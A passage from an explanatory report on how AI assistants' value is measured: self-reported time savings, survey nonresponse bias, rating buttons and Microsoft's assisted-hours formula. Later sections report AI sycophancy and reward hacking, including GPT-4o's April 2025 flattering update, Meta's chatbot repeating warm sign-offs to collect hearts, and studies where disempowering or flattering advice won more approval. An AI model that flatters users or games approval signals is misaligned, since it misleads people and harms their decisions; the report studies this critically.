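The diaries differed from the observed sessions in both directions. They suggested that Copilot saved time on data analysis, whereas the observed users were slower than non-users and did worse work. For presentations, the adjusted diaries showed no saving, but the observed users finished sooner than non-users, with much less accurate slides. The sessions involved only eleven people, too few to support firm conclusions, and the Department for Business and Trade treats them only as supplementary evidence.

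The adjustment probably makes Copilot look worse than it is. If someone spends half an hour on a useful chart that they would never have attempted alone, the evaluators count half an hour lost. Even so, multiplying the adjusted savings by the number of tasks in the diaries gives about two hours a week per person, or roughly 25 minutes per working day, very close to the 26 minutes in the cross-government survey. The agreement suggests that people's estimates do not depend much on whether they answer one general question or fill in a diary. The estimates could still be wrong, because both methods rely on people's guesses about working without Copilot.

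The Department for Business and Trade found no evidence that the time savings from Copilot had raised productivity, but productivity gains were not a key aim of the evaluation, and the department collected little data on them. Colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement among those who had it, but the evaluators interviewed only six colleagues without it.

### OpenAI's survey of its customers' employees

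OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) draws on a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies. All the companies were paying OpenAI customers, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Users said AI saved them 40 to 60 minutes per active day, and 75% of workers said it had improved the speed or quality of their output.

This figure is about twice the one in the British survey, but it measures the saving per "active day", presumably a day on which the person used ChatGPT. Someone who saves 50 minutes on each of two active days in a five-day week averages 20 minutes per working day. The products and jobs also differ. The gap between the figures is therefore not evidence that OpenAI's interest in the result inflated its figure.

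OpenAI's presentation is more questionable. It lists the 40 to 60 minutes under the finding that companies are experiencing "measurable productivity and business impact", but these are users' own estimates. It also says that people who report saving more than ten hours a week use eight times as many credits, its measure of usage, as people who report saving none. OpenAI takes this to mean that the benefit grows as people use AI more. But people whose jobs suit ChatGPT would also use it more, and enthusiasts might use it more and give higher estimates.

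OpenAI also reports that 75% of workers can now complete tasks they previously could not. This may be a more important benefit than the time saved, but it makes the time savings harder to interpret. Without AI, someone who cannot program might have spent several weeks learning to write a script, taken up an afternoon of a colleague's time, or spent no time on it because they would not have attempted it.

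### What self-reports can support

The Government Digital Service had no software to sell, although it ran its trial as part of a government effort to promote AI. It asked for the same kind of estimate as OpenAI did, so its result has the same weakness. Having an independent body run the survey does not help much if respondents still have to imagine how their work would have gone without AI.

Readers cannot correct self-reported time savings by subtracting a standard amount. According to METR, the only study that has compared survey answers with experimental results for the same people and the same measure is its own trial of 16 developers, whose estimates were off by about 40 percentage points on average. Surveys tend to show larger gains than experiments, but part of the difference could be real progress in AI. Most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier, while most of the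 surveys are from 2025 or later, when AI was much better.

Self-reports are more useful for learning what people do with AI and where it fails them. The British diaries showed that some people discarded Copilot's images and that scheduling with it could take longer. An average of 26 minutes would not reveal either problem. METR also values surveys because they are cheap and easy to run inside AI companies, some of which use them in safety decisions. It recommends asking about value, and asking managers or productivity researchers, who may give better-grounded answers.

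Measuring output instead of time has its own problems. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) combined staff surveys and interviews with internal data on how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a central estimate of about twice the previous pace, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

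A customer with too few licences for everyone could get better evidence by allocating them by lottery, then asking staff with and without one how long they spend on the same tasks. The Department for Business and Trade gave about 300 of its 1,000 Copilot licences to randomly chosen staff, but it collected no diaries from a matching group without Copilot. Only about 54 of the 300 diaries it analysed came from the randomly chosen users.

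## When people are asked and which people answer

In the Department for Business and Trade's Copilot trial, the department analysed diaries from about 18% of the staff who received licences at random, compared with about 35% of the other licence holders. A gap like this can change a result even when the questions are neutral and everyone answers truthfully. Some groups of people affected by an AI system can similarly be left out more than others at several stages before their answers reach the data.

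### Losses between access and answers

Surveys inside an AI product normally reach only people with a licence, so they leave out colleagues who check AI-written drafts and customers who receive them. These people may face problems that users never notice, such as the longer code reviews that Chen and Stratton found after firms adopted AI agents.

The survey invitation appears above ChatGPT's message box, so people who have a licence but have stopped using ChatGPT will not see it. OpenAI shows administrators how many users have a licence, how many have ever sent a message, and how many sent one in the last full week. Someone who tried ChatGPT for a month and gave up is included in the first two counts but not the third.

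Active users can miss a survey invitation too. Anthropic shows its survey card only in chat and in Cowork, its tool for longer tasks, so people who use Claude only in other ways don't see it. Moveworks, which makes an AI assistant for companies' employees, sends its survey through chat programs such as Slack and Teams but not through its own web interfaces, according to its help page *Customer Satisfaction Survey (CSAT)*. Müller and Sedley report in *HaTS* (2014) that Google picks users at random for surveys inside its products, but frequent visitors still see the invitation more often than occasional ones.

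Many people who see an invitation dismiss it, and others answer only some of the questions. OpenAI estimates participation from the question with the most answers, so results for other questions may come from fewer people.

### What each schedule gains and whom it misses

| Developer | Who gets the survey | When | What the rule gains | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Workspace members who open ChatGPT | From day 120 and day 240 of the workspace, for 30 days each | Answers from teams with settled habits | People who gave up in the first four months |
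| Anthropic | All members, or groups the administrator picks | Once, at a break in the work | No interruption | People who have stopped using Claude |
| Moveworks | A random 20% of users active in the last 8 days and not asked for 180 days | Wednesdays at 10:00 | Less survey fatigue | Most people who tried the assistant only briefly |
| Google (2014) | A random share of active users | During use, at most once in 12 weeks | Comparable samples from week to week | Some infrequent visitors |

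OpenAI's delay makes sense for measuring how well ChatGPT works for people who have learned to use it. It is less suited to measuring whether ChatGPT was worth buying, because a company pays the same for a licence when its holder gives up in week three. The delay also doesn't guarantee experienced respondents, because OpenAI counts from the day a company created its workspace, and an employee who joined on day 115 is still a beginner when answering.

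Two surveys four months apart can also show satisfaction rising even if nobody's opinion has changed. Suppose 1,000 people use ChatGPT on day 120 and half are satisfied. By day 240, half of the dissatisfied users have stopped using it. That leaves 500 satisfied users and 250 dissatisfied ones, so satisfaction has risen from 50% to 67%.

Administrators can launch an extra survey at any time, and the date they choose may affect the answers. Müller and Sedley describe "change aversion", a temporary drop in satisfaction after a redesign, which Google tracked when it relaunched Google Drive. A survey taken during this drop would show lower satisfaction than one taken a few weeks later. A survey taken in the week after an enthusiastic training course could easily show higher satisfaction than a later one.

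Anthropic never interrupts a running task with the survey card and shows each user a given survey only once. Dismissing the card counts as declining the survey, so someone who closes it because a meeting is about to start isn't asked again. Busy people will presumably be underrepresented. They could be the people who rely on Claude most or the people who never had time to learn it, so it is hard to guess which way this skews the results.

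Moveworks comes closest to asking at an arbitrary moment, since it sends its survey at a fixed hour regardless of what the user has just been doing. People stay eligible for eight days after they last used the assistant, so even those who soon give up may be surveyed. Someone who tries the assistant on a single day and never returns will usually be eligible on only one Wednesday, and so has about a 20% chance of getting the survey. Someone who uses it every week has a 20% chance each Wednesday until picked, which adds up to more than 99% over six months. Over that period, regular users are therefore about five times as likely to be asked as people who quit after one day.

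### How unequal response rates produce bias

Nonresponse bias is the error that arises when people who answer differ from people who do not. For an average or a percentage, its size is

bias = covariance of p and y ÷ average of p

where p is each person's probability of answering and y is the opinion in question, scored here as 1 for satisfied and 0 for dissatisfied. The covariance is positive if satisfied people are more likely to answer, negative if they are less likely to, and zero if satisfaction and answering are unrelated.

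A hypothetical company has 1,000 active users, of whom 60% are satisfied. If 20% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied users answer its survey, the company receives 120 favourable answers and 40 unfavourable ones, so the survey shows 75% satisfaction. In the formula, the average probability of answering is 0.16 and the covariance is 0.12 − 0.16 × 0.60 = 0.024. Dividing 0.024 by 0.16 gives a bias of 0.15, or 15 percentage points.

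The error depends on the ratio between the two groups' response rates, so a higher overall response rate does not necessarily reduce it. If reminders doubled both rates, to 40% for satisfied users and 20% for dissatisfied users, the company would receive twice as many answers and still report 75% satisfaction. If the rates were instead 12% and 10%, the overall response rate would fall to about 11%, but the company would report 64%, which is much closer to the truth.

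The formula also covers people the survey never reaches, since their probability of answering is zero. Suppose the company pays for 2,000 licences, and 1,000 holders have stopped using the assistant or never started. If 20% of those 1,000 would call themselves satisfied, satisfaction among all licence holders is 40%. The survey still shows 75%, which is 35 points too high. The right target is 60% if the claim is about users, but 40% if it is about the value of the purchase, because that should include idle licences.

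Unhappy people can also be more eager to answer. Müller and Sedley warn that feedback forms that are always open to everyone attract people who are having a problem. If dissatisfied users in the example answered at 20% and satisfied users at 10%, the survey would show 43% satisfaction. METR's second trial probably understated AI's benefits because it lost participants who were enthusiastic about AI. In-product surveys seem more likely to err in the developer's favour, because people who dislike a product tend to stop opening it.

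Vaccination surveys, unlike most satisfaction surveys, can be checked against an outside record. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley et al., 2021) compared online surveys with official counts of Americans who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. By May 2021, a very large survey run through Facebook was overestimating uptake by 17 percentage points, and the Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey by 14. A smaller, more traditional poll by Axios and Ipsos was much less biased.

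A reply, *Big data, big problems* (2021), accepts that large surveys don't solve every problem. But it argues that no single number can show whether a survey suits every purpose, and that the measure of data quality used by Bradley and colleagues does not show whether a survey can track trends. Müller and Sedley similarly say that nonresponse in Google's surveys matters less for comparisons over time if it affects every period equally. That condition is hard for a new AI product to meet because dissatisfied users may leave between one survey and the next, as in the example of days 120 and 240.

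Nonresponse is less likely to bias comparisons between randomly assigned groups. Google often assigns users at random to different versions of a product and then surveys each group. Nonresponse affects the groups about equally unless one version drives away more people or makes them less willing to answer.

### How the moment of asking can change a judgement

Müller and Sedley argue that asking people while they use a product avoids errors of memory. This is convincing for questions about the page they are viewing, but less so for OpenAI's question about average weekly hours saved, which people have to answer from memory wherever it appears. People also do not remember an experience as the sum of its moments.

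The best-known evidence comes from *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993). The researchers asked 32 male students to hold one hand in painfully cold water, at 14 °C, for 60 seconds. In another trial, the students did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the temperature rose to about 15 °C, which most found less painful but still unpleasant. When the students had to choose a trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 picked the longer one, although it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more.

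The milder ending seems to explain the choice. Of the 21 students whose reported discomfort clearly decreased during the last 30 seconds, 17 chose the longer trial. The 11 who felt little or no relief split almost evenly. In a replication without the moment-by-moment ratings, 24 of 37 people chose the longer trial.

Later researchers found a similar effect in a hospital. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* (Armitage, 2025) describes a trial in which doctors extended colonoscopies for some randomly chosen patients by briefly leaving the instrument still at the end. Those patients remembered the whole procedure as less unpleasant and were more likely to return for another. Such findings led to the "peak-end rule", the hypothesis that people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end.

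Using software is a much milder experience than either of these, and the evidence on it is mixed. In *The Effects of Interaction Sequencing on User Experience and Preference*, Cockburn, Quinn and Gutwin (2017) had people drag squares onto targets with software assistance that sometimes helped and sometimes got in the way. Participants compared series of the same tasks in different orders. In the first experiment, with 46 people, 63% preferred having the helpful tasks at the end rather than the start, which could have been chance. The second experiment, with 73 people, used a simpler mix of tasks and more annoying hindrances. In that one, 68% preferred a good ending to a good start, and 81% preferred it to a good middle. Two earlier studies had found the expected preference in only one of three conditions with online forms and one of eight with computer games.

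*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022), a meta-analysis of 174 results, found a large correlation (0.58) between the peak and end of an experience and people's later judgement of it. But the plain average of the experience predicted the judgement about as well. In *From Experience to Memory*, Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues (2019) showed 40 students a 14-minute virtual-reality film with pleasant and unpleasant scenes. The average of the experience predicted the students' memories better than its peak and end did.

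The effect also seems to fade. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*, cite research that found that somewhere between three and seven weeks after an event, people begin to rely more on their general knowledge of it than on its details. They also cite a study of three national samples in which how a day ended hardly affected how people rated it.

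None of these experiments tested surveys about AI assistants, but they suggest when the timing of a survey matters most. A user's last task probably has little effect on a considered opinion formed over four months, but it could substantially affect a quick star rating given straight after the task. A developer that asked for such ratings only after a task finished successfully would miss the people who gave up halfway. None of the published rules works that way, although Anthropic's card appears between tasks or after a reply. Anthropic could check whether the timing matters by showing the card to a random half of users at another time, such as when they open the program.

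### Answering under one's own name

Anthropic tells employees on its card that their answers go to their organisation's administrators, not to Anthropic. Administrators can export a file with each respondent's email address beside the answers. OpenAI includes names and email addresses only if the customer turns on a setting for this.

Attaching names to survey answers could bias them in either direction. Employees may hesitate to call the assistant useless if they suspect that management is proud of its AI programme, or if they want to keep a licence that the company could give to a colleague. But an employee who saves ten hours a week has reasons to report two, since the larger number might bring extra work or suggest that the team has too many people. Names might therefore raise quality ratings and lower estimates of hours saved in the same survey. They could also affect who answers, if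 critics find it safer to skip the survey than to lie.

Answers can still be traced to people when their names are left out of the file. Anthropic tags each written answer with the respondent's group, the date and the part of the product they were using. In a team of four, a manager could probably tell who wrote a complaint. Employees logged in to a work account may also assume that their employer can identify them, whatever the settings.

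Attaching names to survey answers has legitimate uses. One of Anthropic's default questions is about a technique that a teammate should copy, and a manager needs to know who described the technique to ask that person for a demonstration. Names also let an analyst compare survey answers with usage records. Each row in OpenAI's export is one person's answer to one question. With names switched off, none of the listed columns would connect that person's answers to each other or to how much they use ChatGPT. Switching names off protects employees, but it also makes it harder for the customer to find out whether only heavy users replied.

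A company could measure how confidentiality affects its staff's survey answers by promising a random half of them that nobody at the company will see their names. To keep that promise, it could have an outside survey firm hold the names and report only totals, which would require a contract and add some delay.

### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to draw a random sample from everyone with a licence and contact them by email, outside the product, which reaches people who have given up on the assistant. The survey can then estimate the average saving per licence, which is the figure a buyer needs. If 1,000 active users save an average of two hours a week and 1,000 idle licence holders save nothing, that figure is one hour a week. Müller and Sedley often aim for about 400 responses, enough for a margin of random error of roughly 5 percentage points. With a 40% response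 rate, that takes 1,000 invitations. A company with 200 employees would have to ask everybody and accept a wider margin. People who never use the assistant are also likely to ignore an email about it, so the sample will still have nonresponse problems.

Following up with people who did not answer can correct for this. In the earlier example, 840 of the 1,000 active users did not respond, and 480 of them were satisfied. If the company picks 84 of the 840 at random and persuades them all to answer, it should find about 48 satisfied, or 57%. Applying that share to all 840 and adding the 120 satisfied people from the original survey gives 600 out of 1,000, the true 60%. In this case, following up thoroughly with 84 people helps more than sending everyone another reminder.

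Some of the 84 will still refuse. A National Academies report on survey nonresponse warns that extraordinary efforts to persuade reluctant people may increase the bias of some estimates, and it cites a 2010 study suggesting that such efforts can lower the quality of answers. An employee who has had three messages from a manager may choose answers carelessly just to stop the reminders. Follow-up also requires a record of who has answered, so a company that promised anonymity would need to store that record separately from the answers.

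Exit surveys are cheaper. A company could send one question to anyone who has not opened the assistant for 30 days, asking why. Developers also want to know why they lose users. Few people will reply, and some will have stopped for reasons unrelated to the product, such as a change of role, so the answers are better for finding problems than for estimating how common they are. Exit surveys also miss people who never had a licence. Those people need a separate survey, like the Department for Work and Pensions' survey of staff without Copilot.

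Unlike outside survey researchers, developers know how much every user uses the product, so they can compare respondents with everyone else and give more weight to groups that answered less often. If light users make up half of all users but a quarter of respondents, each light user's answer should count three times as much as a heavy user's. Müller and Sedley recommend this kind of weighting. It works only if the light users who answered resemble those who did not, and it cannot represent a group in which nobody answered.

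Developers could publish the number of people at every stage of a survey with very little effort. Anthropic already shows administrators how many people are in the chosen audience, how many of them are active and what share responded. Readers can't determine the bias from the response rate alone, but they can use it to work out the range of possible results. If 160 of 1,000 active users respond and 120 of them answer favourably, true satisfaction among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 12% to 96%, depending on the views of the 840 who didn't respond.

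The participation rate also needs a fixed denominator. OpenAI divides by the number of current workspace members. If a company with 2,000 members received 160 answers and then removed the 1,000 members who had never used ChatGPT, its rate would rise from 8% to 16% with no new responses.

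## Thumbs-up ratings and the difference between approval and benefit

Rating buttons avoid some of the problems of surveys. Someone who clicks thumbs up is judging an answer still on the screen, and does not have to remember a month of work or imagine doing it without AI. The click records that one person liked one answer at that moment and chose to rate it.

A thumbs-up records that a user liked an answer, but not whether the answer helped. For example, a manager might ask an AI assistant to summarise a contract, like the summary and click thumbs up. If the summary left out a penalty clause, the manager may not find out for a year. A colleague who relied on the same summary, but had no chance to rate it, may lose money because of the omission.

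### How few answers get a rating

Most answers get no rating. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 Google programmers who used an AI coding assistant for nine weeks. They sent about 36,000 messages and rated about 200 of the replies, or 0.6%. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot receive a heart. *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (2026) reports that students learning English rated about 3% of the AI comments they viewed on their essays. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), users of a tool that reviews research papers voted on about 2.5% of its comments.

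People give feedback far more often when asked. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) describes a trial in which participants were told to give feedback after each completed analysis. They sent 96 responses for 111 conversations.

These rates help show what may explain the satisfaction rate Microsoft reports for Copilot, which is the share of ratings that are thumbs up. That satisfaction rate can be based on as few as 30 ratings from five people in 28 days.

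| Product | What users rated | Share rated | Items behind 30 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's chatbot (hearts only) | Messages | 0.1% | 30,000 |
| Google's coding assistant | Replies | 0.6% | 5,000 |
| Paper-review tool | Comments | 2.5% | 1,200 |
| Essay-feedback tool | Comments viewed | 3% | 1,000 |
| Genomics assistant (feedback requested) | Conversations | 86% | 35 |

If Copilot's users rated answers as often as Google's programmers did, a satisfaction rate would be based on 0.6% of answers. The programmers sent about 97 messages each in nine weeks, or about 43 every 28 days, so a department of about 120 similar users would just reach the threshold. A typical office might need more people, because Nam and colleagues excluded the lightest users.

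A few enthusiasts can also supply most of the ratings. In the essay tool, 259 students gave 588 ratings, and the 71 who rated more than once supplied about two thirds of them.

Ratings and follow-up messages can give very different impressions of user satisfaction. In the essay tool, 92% of ratings were likes. But when Nam and colleagues used an AI model to judge the tone of the programmers' follow-up messages, it classed about 7% of all messages as negative and only 1% as positive. The figures are not directly comparable because the products and users differ. Nam and colleagues suggest that complaints outnumbered praise because people often have to point out a problem to get a better answer, while praise gets them nothing. This explanation could apply to any assistant. Neither the share of likes nor the share of complaints is an estimate of how many answers were good.

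### How the interface affects the count

Some interfaces make disapproval take more effort than approval. In *AI User Feedback*, a set of design rules from the business-software company SAP, one tap submits a thumbs up. A thumbs down can open a form, which may have mandatory fields and which the user must submit with a separate button.

Suppose 100 people tap thumbs up and 50 tap thumbs down, but 15 of the 50 abandon the form asking them to explain their rating. If the software counts only submitted ratings, measured satisfaction rises from 67% to 74%. The form is useful because a developer can do little with an unexplained thumbs down. The software could still collect explanations and avoid this bias by counting the first tap and making the form optional.

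Where the buttons appear can also affect who responds. SAP allows them beside an individual piece of AI output or in a pop-up shown when the AI has finished. Buttons beside the output probably attract people with strong opinions, because the buttons are easy to ignore. A pop-up should draw more users with milder opinions, but it misses anyone who gave up before the AI finished.

Privacy concerns may discourage some people from rating. On Claude.ai, clicking either thumb anonymously shares the full text of the conversation with Anthropic, so a user who has just described a divorce or a confidential deal has a good reason not to click.

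Microsoft's advice on reading the satisfaction rate is also uneven. It counts high satisfaction with high usage in Copilot's favour, but suggests that low satisfaction with high usage might mean employees are struggling and need training. Training may well help some teams, but low satisfaction could also mean that Copilot does their work badly, and the guidance does not mention buying fewer licences. A customer could guard against this by deciding, before seeing the figure, what result would count against renewal.

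### When ratings also train the model

Developers can use ratings to train a model as well as to judge it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring system grades them, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. If the score depends partly on thumbs-up ratings, the model learns to write answers that people approve of, whether or not they are useful.

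Suppose 60% of users approve of a candid answer to a personal question and 50% benefit from it, while 75% approve of a flattering answer and 30% benefit. A model that gives each answer half the time has an approval rate of 67.5% and benefits 40% of users. If training on approval makes it always give the flattering answer, the share of users who benefit falls to 30%, but a developer who tracks only thumbs-up ratings would just see approval rise to 75%.

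Han and colleagues tried this kind of training at Meta. They first built an AI model to predict whether an answer would receive a heart. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with how often users gave hearts. Meta had not trained any of those versions directly to get hearts.

The researchers then trained three new versions that differed only in how much weight the training gave to predicted hearts. In a live test, users gave 9.7% more hearts to the version with a small weight than to the one with none, and 28% more to the version with a large weight. But Meta's separate scores for helpfulness and safety fell for both versions, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight. The researchers write in the paper's introduction that the training maintained helpfulness and safety, which is hard to reconcile with those results.

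The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. When the researchers pushed the training too far, the chatbot began to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often give hearts to end a conversation warmly, so these lines were an easy way to collect them. The researchers therefore recommend combining predicted hearts with other checks when deciding whether to approve a release.

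### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into a similar problem with a model it had already released. On April 24, 2025, it began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was clearly more sycophantic than the old one, flattering people and telling them what they wanted to hear. It also encouraged users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

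OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, called it "relatively thin".

OpenAI's second explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gave much more detail. The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including one that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training score. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main part of that score, which had limited sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change contributed, so the ratings may have been only part of the cause.

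Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, and several were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and researchers at the company were studying related problems.

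OpenAI had to choose between favourable numbers and a vague warning. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said that this "was the wrong call". The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked, because thumbs ratings were among the measures OpenAI used in such tests and had also helped to train the model. A model that had learned to please users who leave ratings would probably do well.

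The decision also shows how a conflict of interest can matter without any dishonesty. OpenAI gained from releasing an update that users liked, and it had numbers that supported the release, while the testers who had doubts had no comparable number to support them.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and publish the known limitations of smaller updates.

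### Experiments on flattering advice

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether users who liked flattering answers were worse off, which the GPT-4o episode did not show. In three experiments, they randomly assigned 2,405 people in the United States to advice that endorsed their side of a conflict or advice that did not.

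In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from an online forum whose members had judged the person in it to be in the wrong, and then read a single reply. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight turns. The table gives the estimated effect of flattering advice, in points on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Participants | Rated quality of the advice | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
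|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the tone of the reply | 804 | +0.64 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, varying the stated source | 801 | +0.90 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +0.46 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants thus gave higher ratings to advice that made them less willing to apologise or put things right. In letters to the other person in the conflict, about 75% of participants who had received unflattering advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering advice. Many participants described the flattering models as "objective" or "fair", so they may not have noticed the flattery.

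Because the assignment was random, the advice must have caused these differences, but it is less certain whether they amount to harm. In the imagined conflicts, the forum's members had at least judged who was at fault. In the live chats, some participants may have been right, and people do not always benefit from apologising to a friend who has treated them badly. Cheng and colleagues also compared endorsement only with disapproval, without a neutral condition, so some of the difference in ratings could come from people's dislike of criticism. They measured intentions shortly after the advice and did not follow participants to see whether their relationships improved.

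### Anthropic's study of rated conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked at real ratings instead, sampling more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They then used an AI model to look for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning they could lead someone to false beliefs, to value judgements that were not really their own, or to actions at odds with their values. For example, a user might ask whether a partner is manipulative, and Claude might say yes after hearing only one side.

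Conversations with a moderate or severe potential of this kind received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. This was true of all three types and consistent across subjects.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. When users seemed to have acted against their values or adopted judgements that were not their own, the share of thumbs-up ratings was well below average. Part of this drop comes from the method, because the researchers often identified these cases by users' expressions of regret. But when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them, the share stayed above average. Most of these users still held the beliefs, so they had no reason to click thumbs down.

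This study cannot show that users approved of a conversation because of its disempowering parts. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different answer. The people who rate conversations may also differ from other users, and the AI model sometimes misclassified conversations. Together with the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, though, the study is fairly strong evidence that the worst advice can get the most approval, at least on personal matters. Neither study provides much evidence about coding or spreadsheets, where users can often check whether an answer works.

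Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, an AI model that scores answers during training, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, generated up to 32 answers to each, and selected the ones that the preference model scored highest. This did not much change the share of disempowering answers. A broader training score may therefore avoid the worst effects of raw thumbs-up ratings, but this one did not correct the problem of disempowering answers.

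Anthropic published an unflattering result about its own product, using conversations that outsiders could not have obtained. This illustrates why developers' own research is valuable despite their conflict of interest.

There is less evidence on long-term benefit. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use, neither of which found a discernible lasting benefit to well-being. In one, people readily followed personal advice from AI but were no better off for it.

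### What ratings do well

Ratings cost little to collect, arrive within seconds and apply to a particular answer. They are especially useful for detecting sudden failures. Suppose a developer's assistant gives a million answers a day, users rate 0.6% of them, and a faulty update cuts the share of thumbs up from 80% to 75%. With 6,000 ratings a day, the margin of random error is about 1 percentage point, so the developer would see the drop within a day. A customer with 30 ratings a month could not detect a drop of that size. OpenAI was monitoring user feedback, among other signals, when it recognised the fault in GPT-4o.

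Negative ratings also help developers decide what to fix. The paper-review tool's developers examined the comments that users had voted down and found that 71% were false alarms, nitpicks or unreasonable requests for more detail.

There is also a more principled argument for ratings. Han and colleagues point out that the experts who usually score answers for developers may not share ordinary users' priorities. If a developer overrode its users' approval in the name of their real interests, many would resent that judgement about their lives. Sharma and colleagues accept that some people may simply want to defer to an AI. These are good reasons to keep asking users what they think, but they do not justify treating a quick click as a considered opinion.

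### Measures to use alongside ratings

The simplest addition to a thumbs-up rating is to ask the same person a week later whether they used the answer, whether it worked and whether they would use it again. This would reveal when people regretted using an answer, but some people would not reply, and the developer would have to keep a record linking each person to the answer they rated.

A delayed question would not catch mistakes that users never notice. To find those, experts could check a random sample of answers, including unrated ones. If 10% of answers contain a serious error, checking 400 answers would give an estimate within about 3 percentage points of that rate. Expert checking costs far more than collecting ratings with a button, and the experts would need permission to read the conversations.

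Developers can also look at what people do with an answer, such as whether a programmer keeps the code, but these records need careful interpretation. Users of the paper-review tool could mark a comment as addressed, and they did so for 41% of the comments they had voted down and 24% of those they had voted up. Some users were probably using the button to clear away bad comments.

Continued use is tempting as a measure because developers already record it, but it can share the same bias as thumbs-up ratings. Han and colleagues found that Meta's users were more likely to remain active in their second week if they had given more positive ratings on their first day. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattering advice also made people about 13% more willing to return.

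To learn how an assistant affects people other than its users, a company could ask those who receive AI-drafted documents whether the drafts are accurate and how long they take to correct. It could also give the assistant to randomly chosen teams and compare their error rates or customer complaints with those of other teams.

A developer should keep at least one of the measures it adds out of training. If it rewards a model when users respond favorably to the question asked a week later, the model may learn to make people feel satisfied for a week.

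## How product dashboards turn usage into hours and money

Surveys and rating buttons miss everyone who does not respond. A usage dashboard avoids this problem because it uses logs of what every user does. But logs only record actions, and a manager deciding whether to renew licences wants to know about benefits. To estimate benefits, Microsoft converts logged actions into "assisted hours", which it also converts into dollars.

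Customers had been asking for a figure like this. In an article introducing the measure, Microsoft says 59% of business leaders in its 2024 survey worried about quantifying AI's productivity gains. Forrester's *Quantifying Microsoft Copilot For Microsoft 365 Use Just Got Easier*, written when the dashboard was new, quotes a client who wanted "hard-dollar ROI" (return on investment) and says the vast majority of Copilot customers could not yet calculate it.

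Microsoft's research, product and marketing teams developed the assisted hours metric together, so people whose job is to sell Copilot helped decide how to measure its benefit. There is nothing improper about that, and marketing staff probably know best what customers want to see.

### The formula and a worked example

The formula that Microsoft publishes amounts to this:

assisted hours = M + 0.1 × (S + C)

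M is the number of meeting hours that users summarised or recapped with Copilot. S is the number of searches and summaries, which includes every prompt to the work version of Copilot Chat. C is the number of "creation" actions, such as drafting a document, rewriting a passage or formatting cells in Excel. The 0.1 is six minutes in hours, so at the default rate of $72 an hour, each search, summary or creation action is worth $7.20.

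The table applies the formula to an invented employee's log for 28 days, then applies lower, equally invented factors to the same log.

| Logged activity | Microsoft's factor | Hours | Lower factor | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 one-hour meetings recapped | Full length | 10 | 5 minutes | 0.8 |
| 100 prompts | 6 minutes | 10 | 1 minute | 1.7 |
| 20 drafts | 6 minutes | 2 | 1 minute | 0.3 |
| Total | | 22 | | 2.8 |
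| Value at $72 an hour | | $1,584 | | $204 |

The employee did the same things in both cases, but one estimate is nearly eight times the other. The true saving could also be higher than Microsoft's figure. If each of the 20 drafts was a slide deck that saved an hour, and Microsoft's other factors were right, the total would be 40 hours.

With factors this large, Copilot can appear to pay for itself easily. If a licence cost $30 a month, five prompts would cover it.

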